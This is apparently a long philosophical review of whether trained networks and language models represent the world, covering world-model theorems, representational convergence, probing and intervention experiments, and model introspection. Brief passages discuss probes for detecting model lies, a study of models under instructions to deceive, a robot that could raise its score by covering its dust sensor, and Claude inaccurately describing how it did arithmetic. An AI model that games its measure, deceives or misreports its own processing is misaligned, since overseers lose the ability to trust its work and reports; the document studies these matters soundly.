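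The result also requires that perception stay the same when goals change. If an apple could look one way to a hungry person and another way to someone who wanted to throw it, each appearance could be tuned to its own purpose. Berke and colleagues cite visual illusions as evidence that perception does not change with goals in this way, because two lines of equal length can still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. They acknowledge that psychologists disagree about how far goals affect perception.

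Dalla Riva proves a more general result for any fixed set of senses that has to serve many tasks. The difference between two states of the world, w₁ and w₂, is

σ²(w₁, w₂) = the average over tasks of [f(w₁) − f(w₂)]²,

where f gives the value of each state for a task. Suppose that fresh and very salty pools are both worth 0 for laying eggs, and are worth 10 and 0 for feeding. If the frog does the two tasks equally often, σ² is ½ × 0² + ½ × 10² = 50. If it only lays eggs, σ² is 0. Senses that cannot separate two states make the frog's estimates of value worse whenever σ² is above 0, and do no harm when it is 0. Selection therefore favours exactly those distinctions that matter to some task. If an animal has too few sensory states for all of them, it should keep the ones that matter most. Hoffman's result is the special case of a single task.

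The proof does not determine which sensory state should go with which pool. If the frog's "fresh" and "salty" states swapped places and the rest of its brain adjusted, the frog would do equally well. On theories that tie content to function, the swap would not make the states inaccurate, because each state's content would change with its function. The frog only needs to be in the state whose function suits the pool it is in.

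The robot's map, which exaggerates the chair legs, fits the same pattern. The exaggeration does no harm while the robot only has to avoid collisions. Once the robot has other tasks, such as fetching a ball from behind a chair, it does better with an accurate map because it can allow a different margin for each task.

### What a successful agent must contain

These results concern perception. Other theorems ask whether an agent that acts successfully must also have a model of how its surroundings change.

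The best-known early attempt is Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970. It shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its surroundings as predictable as possible must always respond to the same situation in the same way. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that this is much less than people often quote the theorem as proving, which is that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Conant and Ashby called the regulator's rule of response a model, but the rule could prescribe the same action in every situation. If the best way to heat an Arctic hut is to leave the heater on all winter, a heater that can't be turned off is a good regulator, although nothing in it varies with the temperature.

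Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result under the following assumptions. The world has a finite number of states, and an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent always sees which state it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent receives a goal and follows a definite rule for choosing actions. A goal can have several steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, and it can offer alternatives. For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

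Anyone who can set such an agent goals and watch its choices can then work out an estimate of P. The error is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose that a sticky door opens 80% of the time when a cleaning robot pushes it. An engineer tells the robot to push the door ten times. The robot succeeds if it turns left first and the door then opens at most r times, or if it turns right first and the door then opens more than r times. If r is 7, the chance of at most seven openings is 32%, so a competent robot turns right. If r is 8, the chance of at most eight openings is 62%, so it turns left. By raising r one step at a time and noting that the robot switches at 8, the engineer can learn that the door opens about eight times in ten without looking inside the robot.

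A less competent robot might switch a little early or late, so the bound on the error depends on its failure rate, δ. For the sticky door, a robot with a failure rate of 0.2 on goals of up to 101 steps gives an estimate that is wrong by at most 0.063. If it has the same failure rate on goals of up to 401 steps, the error is at most 0.032. An agent can therefore fail quite often and still have to contain an accurate model, if it can handle long enough goals.

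An agent that pursues only goals it can achieve with its next action needs no such model. Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent. It needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work. Similarly, in the biological cases, an animal with a single need could manage with a preference for pale ground.

They tested a version of their method on agents trained in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the probabilities with low average error, and the error fell as agents became able to handle longer goals.

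### What the recovered model is a model of

The recovered model describes the actual probabilities that an action will lead from one state to another. It may miss rare events. It also need not include which features cause which at a single moment, because two features that always change together would produce the same probabilities whichever caused the other.

The theorem shows that the agent's choices carry the information a model would contain. It does not show that the agent uses a model to plan, or that any particular part of a network contains one. This result is close to the information condition for content, but showing that the use condition is met requires separate evidence from inside the network.

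The method recovers an accurate model of the world because it assumes that the agent actually succeeds. Richens and colleagues note that if we assume only that the agent does well according to its own model, the same method recovers that model, which may be false. If a robot's model wrongly had the door opening half the time, the robot would switch at the wrong point, and the engineer would recover the mistaken estimate.

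A fair objection is that the result depends heavily on the assumption of competence. The goals in the proof are bets about how often something will happen, and an agent can hardly be good at them without knowing the odds. A cleaning robot may never face such a bet. But the proof requires only a small set of these goals, and more ordinary goals can involve similar choices. For example, a robot with a low battery may have to choose between a short route through the sticky door and a long route around it.

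The assumption that the agent sees everything also rules out most real situations. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and cannot observe the whole state of the world. The failure rate must now be below one half, since an agent that turned left or right with equal probability would reveal nothing about the door. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out, but it must still know the odds to choose the right bet at the start.

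Training for success produces accurate representations of the world when the goals concern the world's real states. Cifuentes points out that if goals concern only what the agent observes, it can succeed perfectly without knowing the world behind its observations. If everything looks the same, for instance, every goal about appearances is trivial. A less extreme case is a robot whose score depends on a low reading from its dust sensor. The robot needs an accurate model of the sensor's readings, but if covering the sensor lowers the reading as much as cleaning does, the score doesn't require the robot to represent how much dust is on the floor.

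### Networks that come to resemble one another

If success requires accurate representation, different networks that succeed should come to represent things in similar ways, because the world they represent is the same. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one learned from pictures and another from text.

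Huh and colleagues found that the similarities among items in different models' activations matched more closely as the models became larger and better. Suppose a researcher gives 1,000 photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model, and records the activations for each item. One test finds the ten photographs whose activations are closest to those for a photograph of a beagle, and the ten captions whose activations are closest to those for the beagle's caption. If six of the ten photographs belong to captions on the second list, the overlap for that item is 0.6. Other tests compare the whole pattern of similarities among the 1,000 items.

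Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers allow 2,304, so the best score will tend to be higher even if the models have nothing in common. To correct for this, researchers can shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the photographs and measure how high the scores still are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that this correction largely removed the upward trend in measures of the whole pattern. The trend in overlap between nearest neighbours remained, but the distances between those neighbours did not converge across models.

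Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction itself can make the larger trend disappear because of how it treats the best match over many layers. They conclude that whether the whole pattern converges remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to.

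Landau and Keren (2026) object in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similarity between models does not determine what their states are about. Two models may group the same photographs together because they represent dogs, or because they represent textures common in photographs of dogs. They think the evidence is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures.

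Convergence is also poor evidence of accuracy when the models have a common source of error. Two newspapers that print the same story provide little extra support for it if both took it from the same agency. Models trained on much the same internet text could agree on the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Agreement between a model trained on pictures and one trained on text is more informative, because photographs are not copied from what people write. The two models may still share some errors, because people choose what to photograph and often write the captions.

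### A network that predicted orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that makes excellent predictions has also learned why they come true. They chose the motion of planets because its history contains both achievements. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses and could predict their positions very precisely. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force of gravity,

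F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law applies to falling apples and tides, which Kepler's ellipses do not cover.

The researchers simulated ten million sequences of planetary positions and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, and gave it the true force for only 1% of the positions. A system that already relied on Newton's law should need few examples, but the network predicted the forces badly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions of the force's strength, they got a different and meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems.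 In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

In a similar result with the board game Othello, a network's reconstruction of the board was often wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

Part of the result for planets arises because doubling a planet's mass doubles the force on it but hardly changes its path, since a heavier planet is also harder to move. If a network only has to predict paths, representing the planet's mass hardly improves its predictions, but the strength of the force can't be calculated without that mass. In Dalla Riva's terms, two planets that differ only in mass have a σ² close to 0. This doesn't explain the whole result, because a planet's mass stays the same along its orbit. A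 network that used Newton's law could still have correctly represented the direction of the force and how its strength changes with distance.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced more of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the vectors for two neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as those for two distant ones, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not calculate a force that depends on distance.

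Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training so that small errors would not build up. What the networks learned depended on how many earlier positions they were given. Networks given 100 encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and forces less well, while networks given only the last two did the reverse. Two positions are enough to work out a planet's present motion, and from that its next position by Newton's law, but it is hard to fit an ellipse to them.

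The networks that learned ellipses also made better predictions, because some of the noise cancels out over 100 positions. Training for success therefore favoured Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces. The planets do move in ellipses, and the networks represented the dimensions of those ellipses correctly, so they had an accurate model of the orbits but a poorer one of the forces behind them. Liu and colleagues relied on probes, so their results show that the networks contained this information, but not that a network with accurate forces would apply them to a new problem, as Vafa and colleagues had required of theirs.

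### When success requires accuracy

A system needs to represent a feature accurately if differences in that feature change which action will succeed and the same representation has to serve many goals. The representation needs to be accurate only about that feature, and only as precise as the goals require. An orbit predictor needs positions but hardly needs masses. A robot that only has to avoid collisions needs to know where not to drive, but one that runs many errands also needs to know the widths of the furniture.

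Varied goals matter because a narrow task usually has several solutions. Someone can predict orbits using ellipses or forces, and can avoid a chair using an accurate map or an exaggerated one. Each additional task rules out some of these solutions, and so do new surroundings. This may be why the navigation agents trained by Wijmans and colleagues formed maps, since a memorised list of turns would not have helped them in an unfamiliar house.

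The measure of success also has to depend on the feature itself. If it depends instead on a sensor reading or a rater's opinion, training favours accuracy about the reading or the opinion. Even the right measure doesn't guarantee that training will find an accurate representation, as the network with 7,000 intervals shows. The theorems describe what successful agents must contain, but they do not imply that every training method will produce one.

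Naturalists have a good answer to Plantinga for everyday perception. People use the same eyes to find food, avoid traffic and thread needles, and they fail at these tasks if they are badly wrong about sizes and distances. Naturalists have less reason to trust beliefs that made no difference to anyone's success, and our ancestors did not need a correct theory of matter or of the mind. Scientists have to test such theories themselves, by applying them to problems they were not designed for. Kepler's and Newton's theories are hard to tell apart by the orbit of one planet, but only Newton's predicts the tides. A theory of what a network represents can be tested in the same way if it predicts how the network will behave after someone changes its activations.

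## What interpretability experiments show about content

A language model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. Modern models usually do, and researchers often explain this by saying that the model represents the subject as plural. That claim is about content, but researchers can measure only activations. They have to find a vehicle in the network and then argue that it is about the subject's number.

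Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, use the word "feature" both for a pattern in the activations and for what the pattern stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. This makes it easy to miss the step from finding a pattern to establishing what it represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend separating the two meanings, because finding out what a model represents is a different task from finding out where in the model it is represented.

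### Harding's three tests

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turns the information and use conditions into experiments and adds a test for misrepresentation.

To test for information, a researcher trains a probe on activations from some sentences, labelled "singular" or "plural", and tries it on others. Let Z be the property and h the activations. Their mutual information can be written as

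I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's average error, measured in bits, cannot be lower than H(Z|h), so a good probe guarantees a minimum amount of information. For example, if half of the sentences have plural subjects, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe that is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time has an average error of 0.47 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.53 bits.

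Harding proposes testing whether a model uses information about a property by changing its activations so that probes predict that property with less confidence but predict other properties as before. If the model uses the information, its output should get worse in the expected way. For example, if it gave "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%, removing information about grammatical number should bring both close to 50%. If the model switches to "was" instead, the change has probably disturbed something else, such as tense.

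Harding's test for misrepresentation starts with an error in a model's output. Suppose a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher shifts the activations towards values that probes classify as "noun". If the model then becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, the result supports the suspicion.

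These tests are harder because researchers don't know how the later layers of a network decode its activations. Harding uses probes, preferably simple ones, as stand-ins for the unknown decoder, and asks that a change affect all the plausible probes. In practice, a researcher trains several probes and treats them as a sample of the plausible ones. Researchers also can't check every other property, so a change may have disturbed one they didn't think to measure.

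Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a similar list of conditions but requires robust behaviour instead of success. A traveller who holds her map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but she is still using the map. This is a good reason to count any intelligible change in behaviour as evidence of use, whether the output gets better or worse. But the traveller's error is in how she uses the map, and researchers who want to locate an error in the representation itself need something like Harding's last test.

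### Correcting a plural

Millière and Buckner apply the whole procedure to grammatical number. The researcher first trains a probe to classify subjects as singular or plural from the activations at one layer, then removes the information about number and checks whether verbs stop agreeing with their subjects. When Lasri and colleagues did this in 2022, agreement got worse.

For the last step, the researcher needs a sentence that the model gets wrong. Suppose the model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If the probe classifies the activations as plural, the researcher shifts them to values that the probe classifies as singular and changes nothing else. If the model now writes "is", that is evidence that it had misrepresented the subject as plural and that this caused the mistake.

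The evidence is open to challenge because the same pattern might represent the coming verb instead of the subject. A faulty plan to write "are" would also show up as plural, and correcting it would also produce "is". A further experiment could test this with the unfinished sentence "The key to the cabinets rusted, so we replaced". Its verbs have the same form for singular and plural subjects, but the model would still have to choose between "it" and "them". If the pattern affects this choice as well as the choice of verb, it is more plausibly about the key. As with the frog that needed to tell fresh water from salty water for one task but not another, several uses of a representation narrow down its content more than one use can.

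Millière and Buckner add that these results alone cannot show that the plural reading was a mistake. Whether it was a mistake depends on the pattern's function. If training kept the pattern because matching the subject helped the network predict verbs, then its function is to match the subject.

### A game board inside a network

The best-known experiment of this kind used Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on lists of Othello moves. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each of the board's 64 squares as black, white or empty. The probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, or about one per board.

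In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein explain why even such a low error rate is inconclusive. The activations might record only the moves, and a powerful probe could have learned the rules of Othello during training and worked out the board from those moves. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations so that the probe classified a square differently. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the edited board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

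Later in 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that much simpler linear probes could also recover the board. These probes only multiply each activation by a fixed number and add up the results. They had done badly at separating black pieces from white ones, but they did well once the researchers changed the labels to "belongs to the player about to move" and "belongs to the opponent". The network had to predict the moves of both players in turn, so ownership was the more useful distinction. Probing thus helped to correct the researchers' first guess about what the network represented.

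Researchers reported in 2024 that Othello-GPT relies on many separate local rules, some of which conflict, and adds up their results. According to Millière and Buckner, there is no evidence that it plays out possible future moves before choosing one. The patterns for individual squares of the board still pass the tests for information and use, but together they resemble overlapping partial descriptions more than a single representation of the board. This may be why the boards that researchers reconstructed in another study were often wrong but still allowed the right moves.

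### From Dallas to Austin

In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model then in commercial use, produced "Austin" to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled its capital.

The researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how much each feature contributes to later ones. A group of features they interpreted as "Texas" lay between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with the corresponding California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also included a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

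Swapping one set of features for another gives stronger evidence about their content than removing them. If the researchers had deleted the Texas features and the model had failed, they might just have broken something. If the replacement features represent "California", the model should give one particular new answer, and it did. The experiment cannot rule out every alternative, since the Texas features might represent "the place governed from Austin" rather than the state as a whole. Repeating the swap with questions about the state's largest city or its neighbours would help to distinguish these interpretations.

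Goldstein and Levinstein value this kind of work because it follows several representations through a chain of reasoning. They also cite its finding that the same central features became active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, which makes it less likely that the features stand for particular words. But the graphs come from a simplified substitute for the model, so the researchers had to confirm them with interventions on the model itself. They reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

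### Probes for truth

If a model's activations revealed whether it took a statement to be true, researchers could compare that with what it wrote and so detect lies. A typical truth probe calculates

P(true) = σ(w·x + b),

where x is the list of activations, w and b are numbers that the probe learns, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In 2023 two groups, one led by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell and the other by Collin Burns, reported that probes could recover the truth of statements from activations. Azaria and Mitchell described their method as extracting the model's belief.

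Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested such probes on new statements and found that probes trained on statements like "Paris is the capital of France" did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. A probe that ignored the word "not" would do this, because it would misclassify the negation of every statement it had classified correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann suspected that the probes had learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth in the training examples, such as being a simple, positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

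Image classifiers can make the same mistake. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes a network that recognised pictures of horses very well. Researchers then discovered that all the horse pictures in its training data had a watermark, which the network had learned to detect. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the network's high score did not reveal the problem.

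Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded to the criticism of truth probes by using new sets of statements and by intervening on models to check whether the directions they found affected what the models wrote. Williams and colleagues present this as a case where a philosophical objection improved the experiments.

Even a probe that generalises well may track the wrong thing. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) examines models that answer "True" or "False", sometimes under instructions to deceive. It uses linear probes to predict a model's answer from activations just before it responds. When an honest model has accurate information, its answer matches the truth, so no probe could distinguish the two. Instructions to lie make them differ, which helps show whether a pattern in the activations tracks the statement's truth or only the model's next word.

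### Standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for calling an internal state belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** it should generally track the truth.
- **Coherence:** it should respect logical relations, so that a model does not accept both a statement and its negation.
- **Uniformity:** the same method should decode it whether the subject is geography or medicine.
- **Use:** it should guide what the model writes.

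The failure on negations violates the coherence standard. Uniformity is also required because researchers could get good results in every field by training a new probe for each one, even if the model had no general way of marking statements as true. Millière and Buckner report Herrmann and Levinstein's assessment that existing methods do not meet all four standards at once.

Herrmann and Levinstein think that the better a state meets the standards, the more useful it is to treat the state as belief-like. This seems right, because people also hold inconsistent beliefs and sometimes act against them.

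Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argue that none of the usual methods for measuring a model's confidence is reliable. A model's stated confidence depends partly on random sampling. Repeating a question and counting the answers gives different results at different sampling settings. The probability that a model assigns to a token is not its confidence in a statement, since there are many ways to word the same fact.

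Budding suggests a weaker standard, tacit knowledge, which she takes from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if some structure inside it causes the behaviour that the rule describes, although the rule is not written down anywhere in the system. Behaving in line with the rule is not enough. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly might respond to the shape of their ears or of their pupils, and an experimenter can find out which only by examining its inner workings. An experimenter can show that a model has tacit knowledge without settling whether it believes anything.

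### Chalmers's search for whole propositions

Most interpretability experiments look for features that represent objects or properties, such as Texas or plural. The philosopher David Chalmers proposes also looking for propositions, which are claims that something is the case, and for the model's attitudes toward them. A list of active features cannot settle which proposition a model represents. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" involve the same animal, person and action, but one can be true while the other is false.

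A model must keep track of which item has which role. In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found a possible mechanism. In certain tasks, language models connect a thing to its attribute by adding a kind of matching tag to the activations for each. If a passage describes a red box and a blue cup, such tags would link red to the box and blue to the cup.

An earlier experiment came close to editing a whole proposition. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin instead of Paris. The model then wrote that people walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Budding explains that the change affected related sentences as well as the targeted one, which suggests that the researchers had altered something closer to a fact than to a phrase.

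But researchers have found that models that learn that A is B often fail to conclude that B is A, a weakness known as the reversal curse. If a model associates the tower with Berlin but not Berlin with the tower, that association plays only part of the role of a proposition. Researchers following Chalmers's proposal would need to test an edit in both directions and in inferences that combine it with other facts.

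Researchers would also have to identify the attitude. Someone who believes that the house is on fire and someone who intends to set it on fire represent the same proposition, but they will act very differently. Chalmers uses a broad notion of attitude so that researchers can look for such differences in models without first deciding whether models have beliefs and desires like ours.

### Features in untrained networks

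A probe can find only what a researcher has thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders avoid this restriction. These separate networks learn to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, and researchers then look at which inputs activate each entry. In one of Anthropic's models, researchers found thousands of entries that seemed to stand for things such as particular people or errors in computer code.

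Goldstein and Levinstein think this partly answers the worry that probes impose their labels on a network, because the entries come from the network's own activations. But a 2025 result from Heap and colleagues weakens this reply. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, then used an automated procedure to describe the entries and score how well each description predicted when its entry was active. In many settings, the random models scored about as well as trained ones.

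A network with random weights still turns different words into different activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature that becomes active at the word "Tuesday". The feature is easy to interpret because the text contains a clear pattern, not because the network has learned anything about days of the week. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing trained models with random ones, and measuring how abstract the features are.

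A larger dictionary often splits one entry into several finer ones, which also makes it hard to identify one correct list of features. Williams and colleagues doubt that such a list exists. They compare the problem to biology, where a body can be described in terms of organs, cells or molecules for different purposes. Content need not be a matter of choice, however, even if several descriptions are acceptable. "Dog" and "spaniel" can both describe what a state responds to, but whether the state responds differently to spaniels and poodles is a fact about the network.

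### Matching any algorithm to any network

Some researchers test whether a network carries out a whole algorithm. Suppose the network receives two pairs of shapes and must answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one matches. One algorithm for this task decides whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

A test of this hypothesis uses two inputs, one in which both pairs match and one in which neither does. The right answer for each is "yes". Copying the algorithm's result for the first pair from one calculation into the other gives it one match and one mismatch, so it answers "no". The researcher then copies the corresponding part of the network's activations and checks whether the network also answers "no". The percentage of agreement over many such swaps measures how well the algorithm fits the network.

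To find the corresponding part, researchers use an alignment map, which translates the activations into new coordinates. They make the swap in those coordinates and translate back. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which here do little more than rotate the coordinates. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under a few fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task if any reversible map is allowed.

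Two of the conditions show roughly how this is possible. The first requires that different inputs always produce different activations, so the map can in effect identify the input and look up what the algorithm would have done with it. The second requires that, at every layer, some activation pattern produces each possible answer, so the map can translate a swap into a pattern that produces the required answer. The researcher then attributes to the network computation that the map performs.

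Sutter and colleagues confirmed that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model has to supply "Juana". With a complex map, an algorithm for this task perfectly fitted even models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the fit with the complex map was almost perfect from the start of training onward. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained.

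### What blocks the trivial match

The theorem resembles Newman's objection, except that the researcher freely chooses a map instead of a relation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) compares the theorem with arguments by Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, physical systems carry out almost any computation. A causal requirement is not enough to solve this problem, though philosophers had expected it to be. The alignment tests already include one, because they change the activations and observe the effect.

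The obvious remedy is to restrict the map. One reason to prefer linear maps is that the next layer of a network begins by multiplying the activations by weights and adding up the results, so it can use linearly encoded information directly. Baker, Lange and colleagues make a similar point about the eye in *Use and usability* (2026). Signals leaving the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them a great deal before it can use that information. If a probe did all this processing itself, its results would reflect the probe more than the retina.

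Linearity cannot be the whole answer, however, because there is good evidence that networks encode some features non-linearly. A strict limit will miss real representations, but with no limit researchers can find whatever they are looking for. This is the dilemma in the title of Sutter's paper, and nobody has a general rule for how strict the limit should be.

Two checks make this problem easier to manage. Researchers can learn the map from some inputs and test it on inputs of a different kind, since the theorem doesn't guarantee that a map will work beyond the cases it was built for. They can also apply a map of the same complexity to an untrained network. If it works equally well there, the match cannot be evidence of what training produced. In Sutter's experiments, simpler maps became sufficient as training went on, and reporting only the perfect scores would have hidden this effect of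 training.

On theories of function, the untrained network represents nothing, however well an algorithm fits it, which makes it the right comparison. Someone who thinks present structure is enough for content needs another reason to dismiss that fit.

### The case for representation and the doubters

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy the main conditions philosophers have placed on representation. For each condition, the table lists their evidence and the most serious doubt.

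| Condition | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Activations carry information about the world | Probes recovered the locations of places and the dates of events from Llama-2 models | A probe may do much of the work itself |
| Activations affect the output | Edits to the Othello board changed the predicted moves | With a free choice of map, even random networks pass |
| Processing resembles sensible reasoning | Some small networks learned general methods | Others rely on many separate rules |
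| Structure mirrors the world | GPT-3 could extend colour codes from reds to blues | Different things can share a structure |
| A selective process produced the states | Training keeps weights that reduce error | It may select for matching text, not facts |

The most persuasive examples come from small networks. Nanda and colleagues trained one to add numbers as on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. It first memorised the examples, then switched to a method that places the numbers on a circle and adds the angles. Memorisation alone cannot explain how it solved sums it had not seen. Adam Shai and colleagues found that networks that learned to predict the output of a process with hidden states came to encode the probability of each state. The activations also contained information about later outputs, although the networks only had to predict the next one.

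Sceptics reply that large language models succeed by memorising text and combining shortcuts. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models generalise to cases they have not seen, but they accept some of the negative evidence, including that models such as GPT-4o failed on simple variants of a well-known puzzle about working out someone's birthday from what other people know. They suggest that a model may have extremely complex representations that depend heavily on context.

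That is possible, but it makes the claim harder to test, because almost any failure could count as a sign of complexity. A better defence is to make narrower claims. The evidence that an internal state tracks grammatical number, or who owns a square in Othello, does not depend on whether the same network reasons well about birthdays. Yetman similarly argues that representations drive some of a model's behaviour, but leaves open whether they are about the world or only about features of text.

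Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about whether models have minds, because they think it is an open question whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They also admit that a Roomba robot vacuum may satisfy some of the conditions on representation to some degree.

### Which requirements experiments can test

Experimenters can most directly test whether content is relevant to behaviour. An intervention shows that the vehicle has an effect, and a swap such as Texas for California shows that the effect is the one we would expect from its supposed content. Egan could still say that the vehicle alone causes the behaviour. To answer her, a naturalist needs an account such as Dretske's, on which content explains why the vehicle has its present effects.

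Experiments can also show part of how training affects whether a network's internal states are accurate. Researchers can train networks on different objectives and check which objectives lead to accurate states, or reward a network for matching a common mistake and check whether its states follow the mistake or the truth. But they have to know what a state is about before they can judge whether it is accurate.

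Whether a representation can be wrong also depends on theory. Changing the activations can turn "are" into "is", and grammar determines which verb is correct, but it takes a theory of content to show that the earlier state was itself mistaken and not just unhelpful. The requirement that content be physical is also partly theoretical. Probes and interventions locate vehicles, the physical states that carry content, but the claim that this content consists in history, use or structure is a philosophical account of the findings.

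No experiment on a language model could establish that the experimenters have thoughts about anything. Neuroscientists can look for vehicles in human brains with similar methods and test whether those vehicles affect behaviour. But to interpret the results, they have to rely on their own ability to represent brains, sentences and the difference between one verb and another.

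## How accurately language models report their own states

Researchers can also compare a language model's account of its own processing with its activations. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path through the network approximated the total, another computed its last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

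People also give false explanations in good faith, which psychologists call confabulation. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose between identical pairs of stockings. They tended to take the pair on the far right, but said they had chosen it for its quality. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites this research as a reason for caution about models. The shoppers knew which pair they had taken but were wrong about why, much as Claude gave the right sum but described the wrong method. Claude's explanation, however, probably came from text about how people add, so it described a different kind of system.

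A model's statements about itself can concern general facts, its present situation or its current processing. "I am a language model" is a general fact that it could have learned from text about AI. Its situation includes whether the conversation is a test, which the model has to infer from the text in front of it. Its processing is the calculation in its activations, such as the two paths that led to 95. A model can be accurate about one of these and not the others. Similarly, a patient may know that people have livers and that she is in hospital without being able to tell how well her own liver is working.

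### When a report depends on the state it describes

An accurate report may not depend on the state it describes. For example, a model may call itself a transformer, the type of network that most language models use, only because it learned the phrase in training. To find out whether a report depends on a state, researchers have to change the state, keep the input text the same and see whether the report changes.

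In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) define a model's report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model's reply described reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the model was imitating what human writers say about their work.

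Their positive example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's writing is. The network gives each possible next token a score z, and the software picks a token with probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. If one token is four times as likely as another when T is 1, it is 16 times as likely when T is 0.5 and twice as likely when T is 2. The software applies the temperature after the network has calculated its scores, so the network has no direct access to the setting.

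Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a low temperature it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low", while at a high temperature it wrote about hordes stampeding for love and answered "high". They count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the style of the sentence, which in turn affected the answer.

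Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that the definition is too broad. Suppose a doctor takes a sleeping patient's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. If she reads it and says that she has a fever, her report is accurate and her body temperature caused it, but she has not introspected, because anyone else could have read the thermometer.

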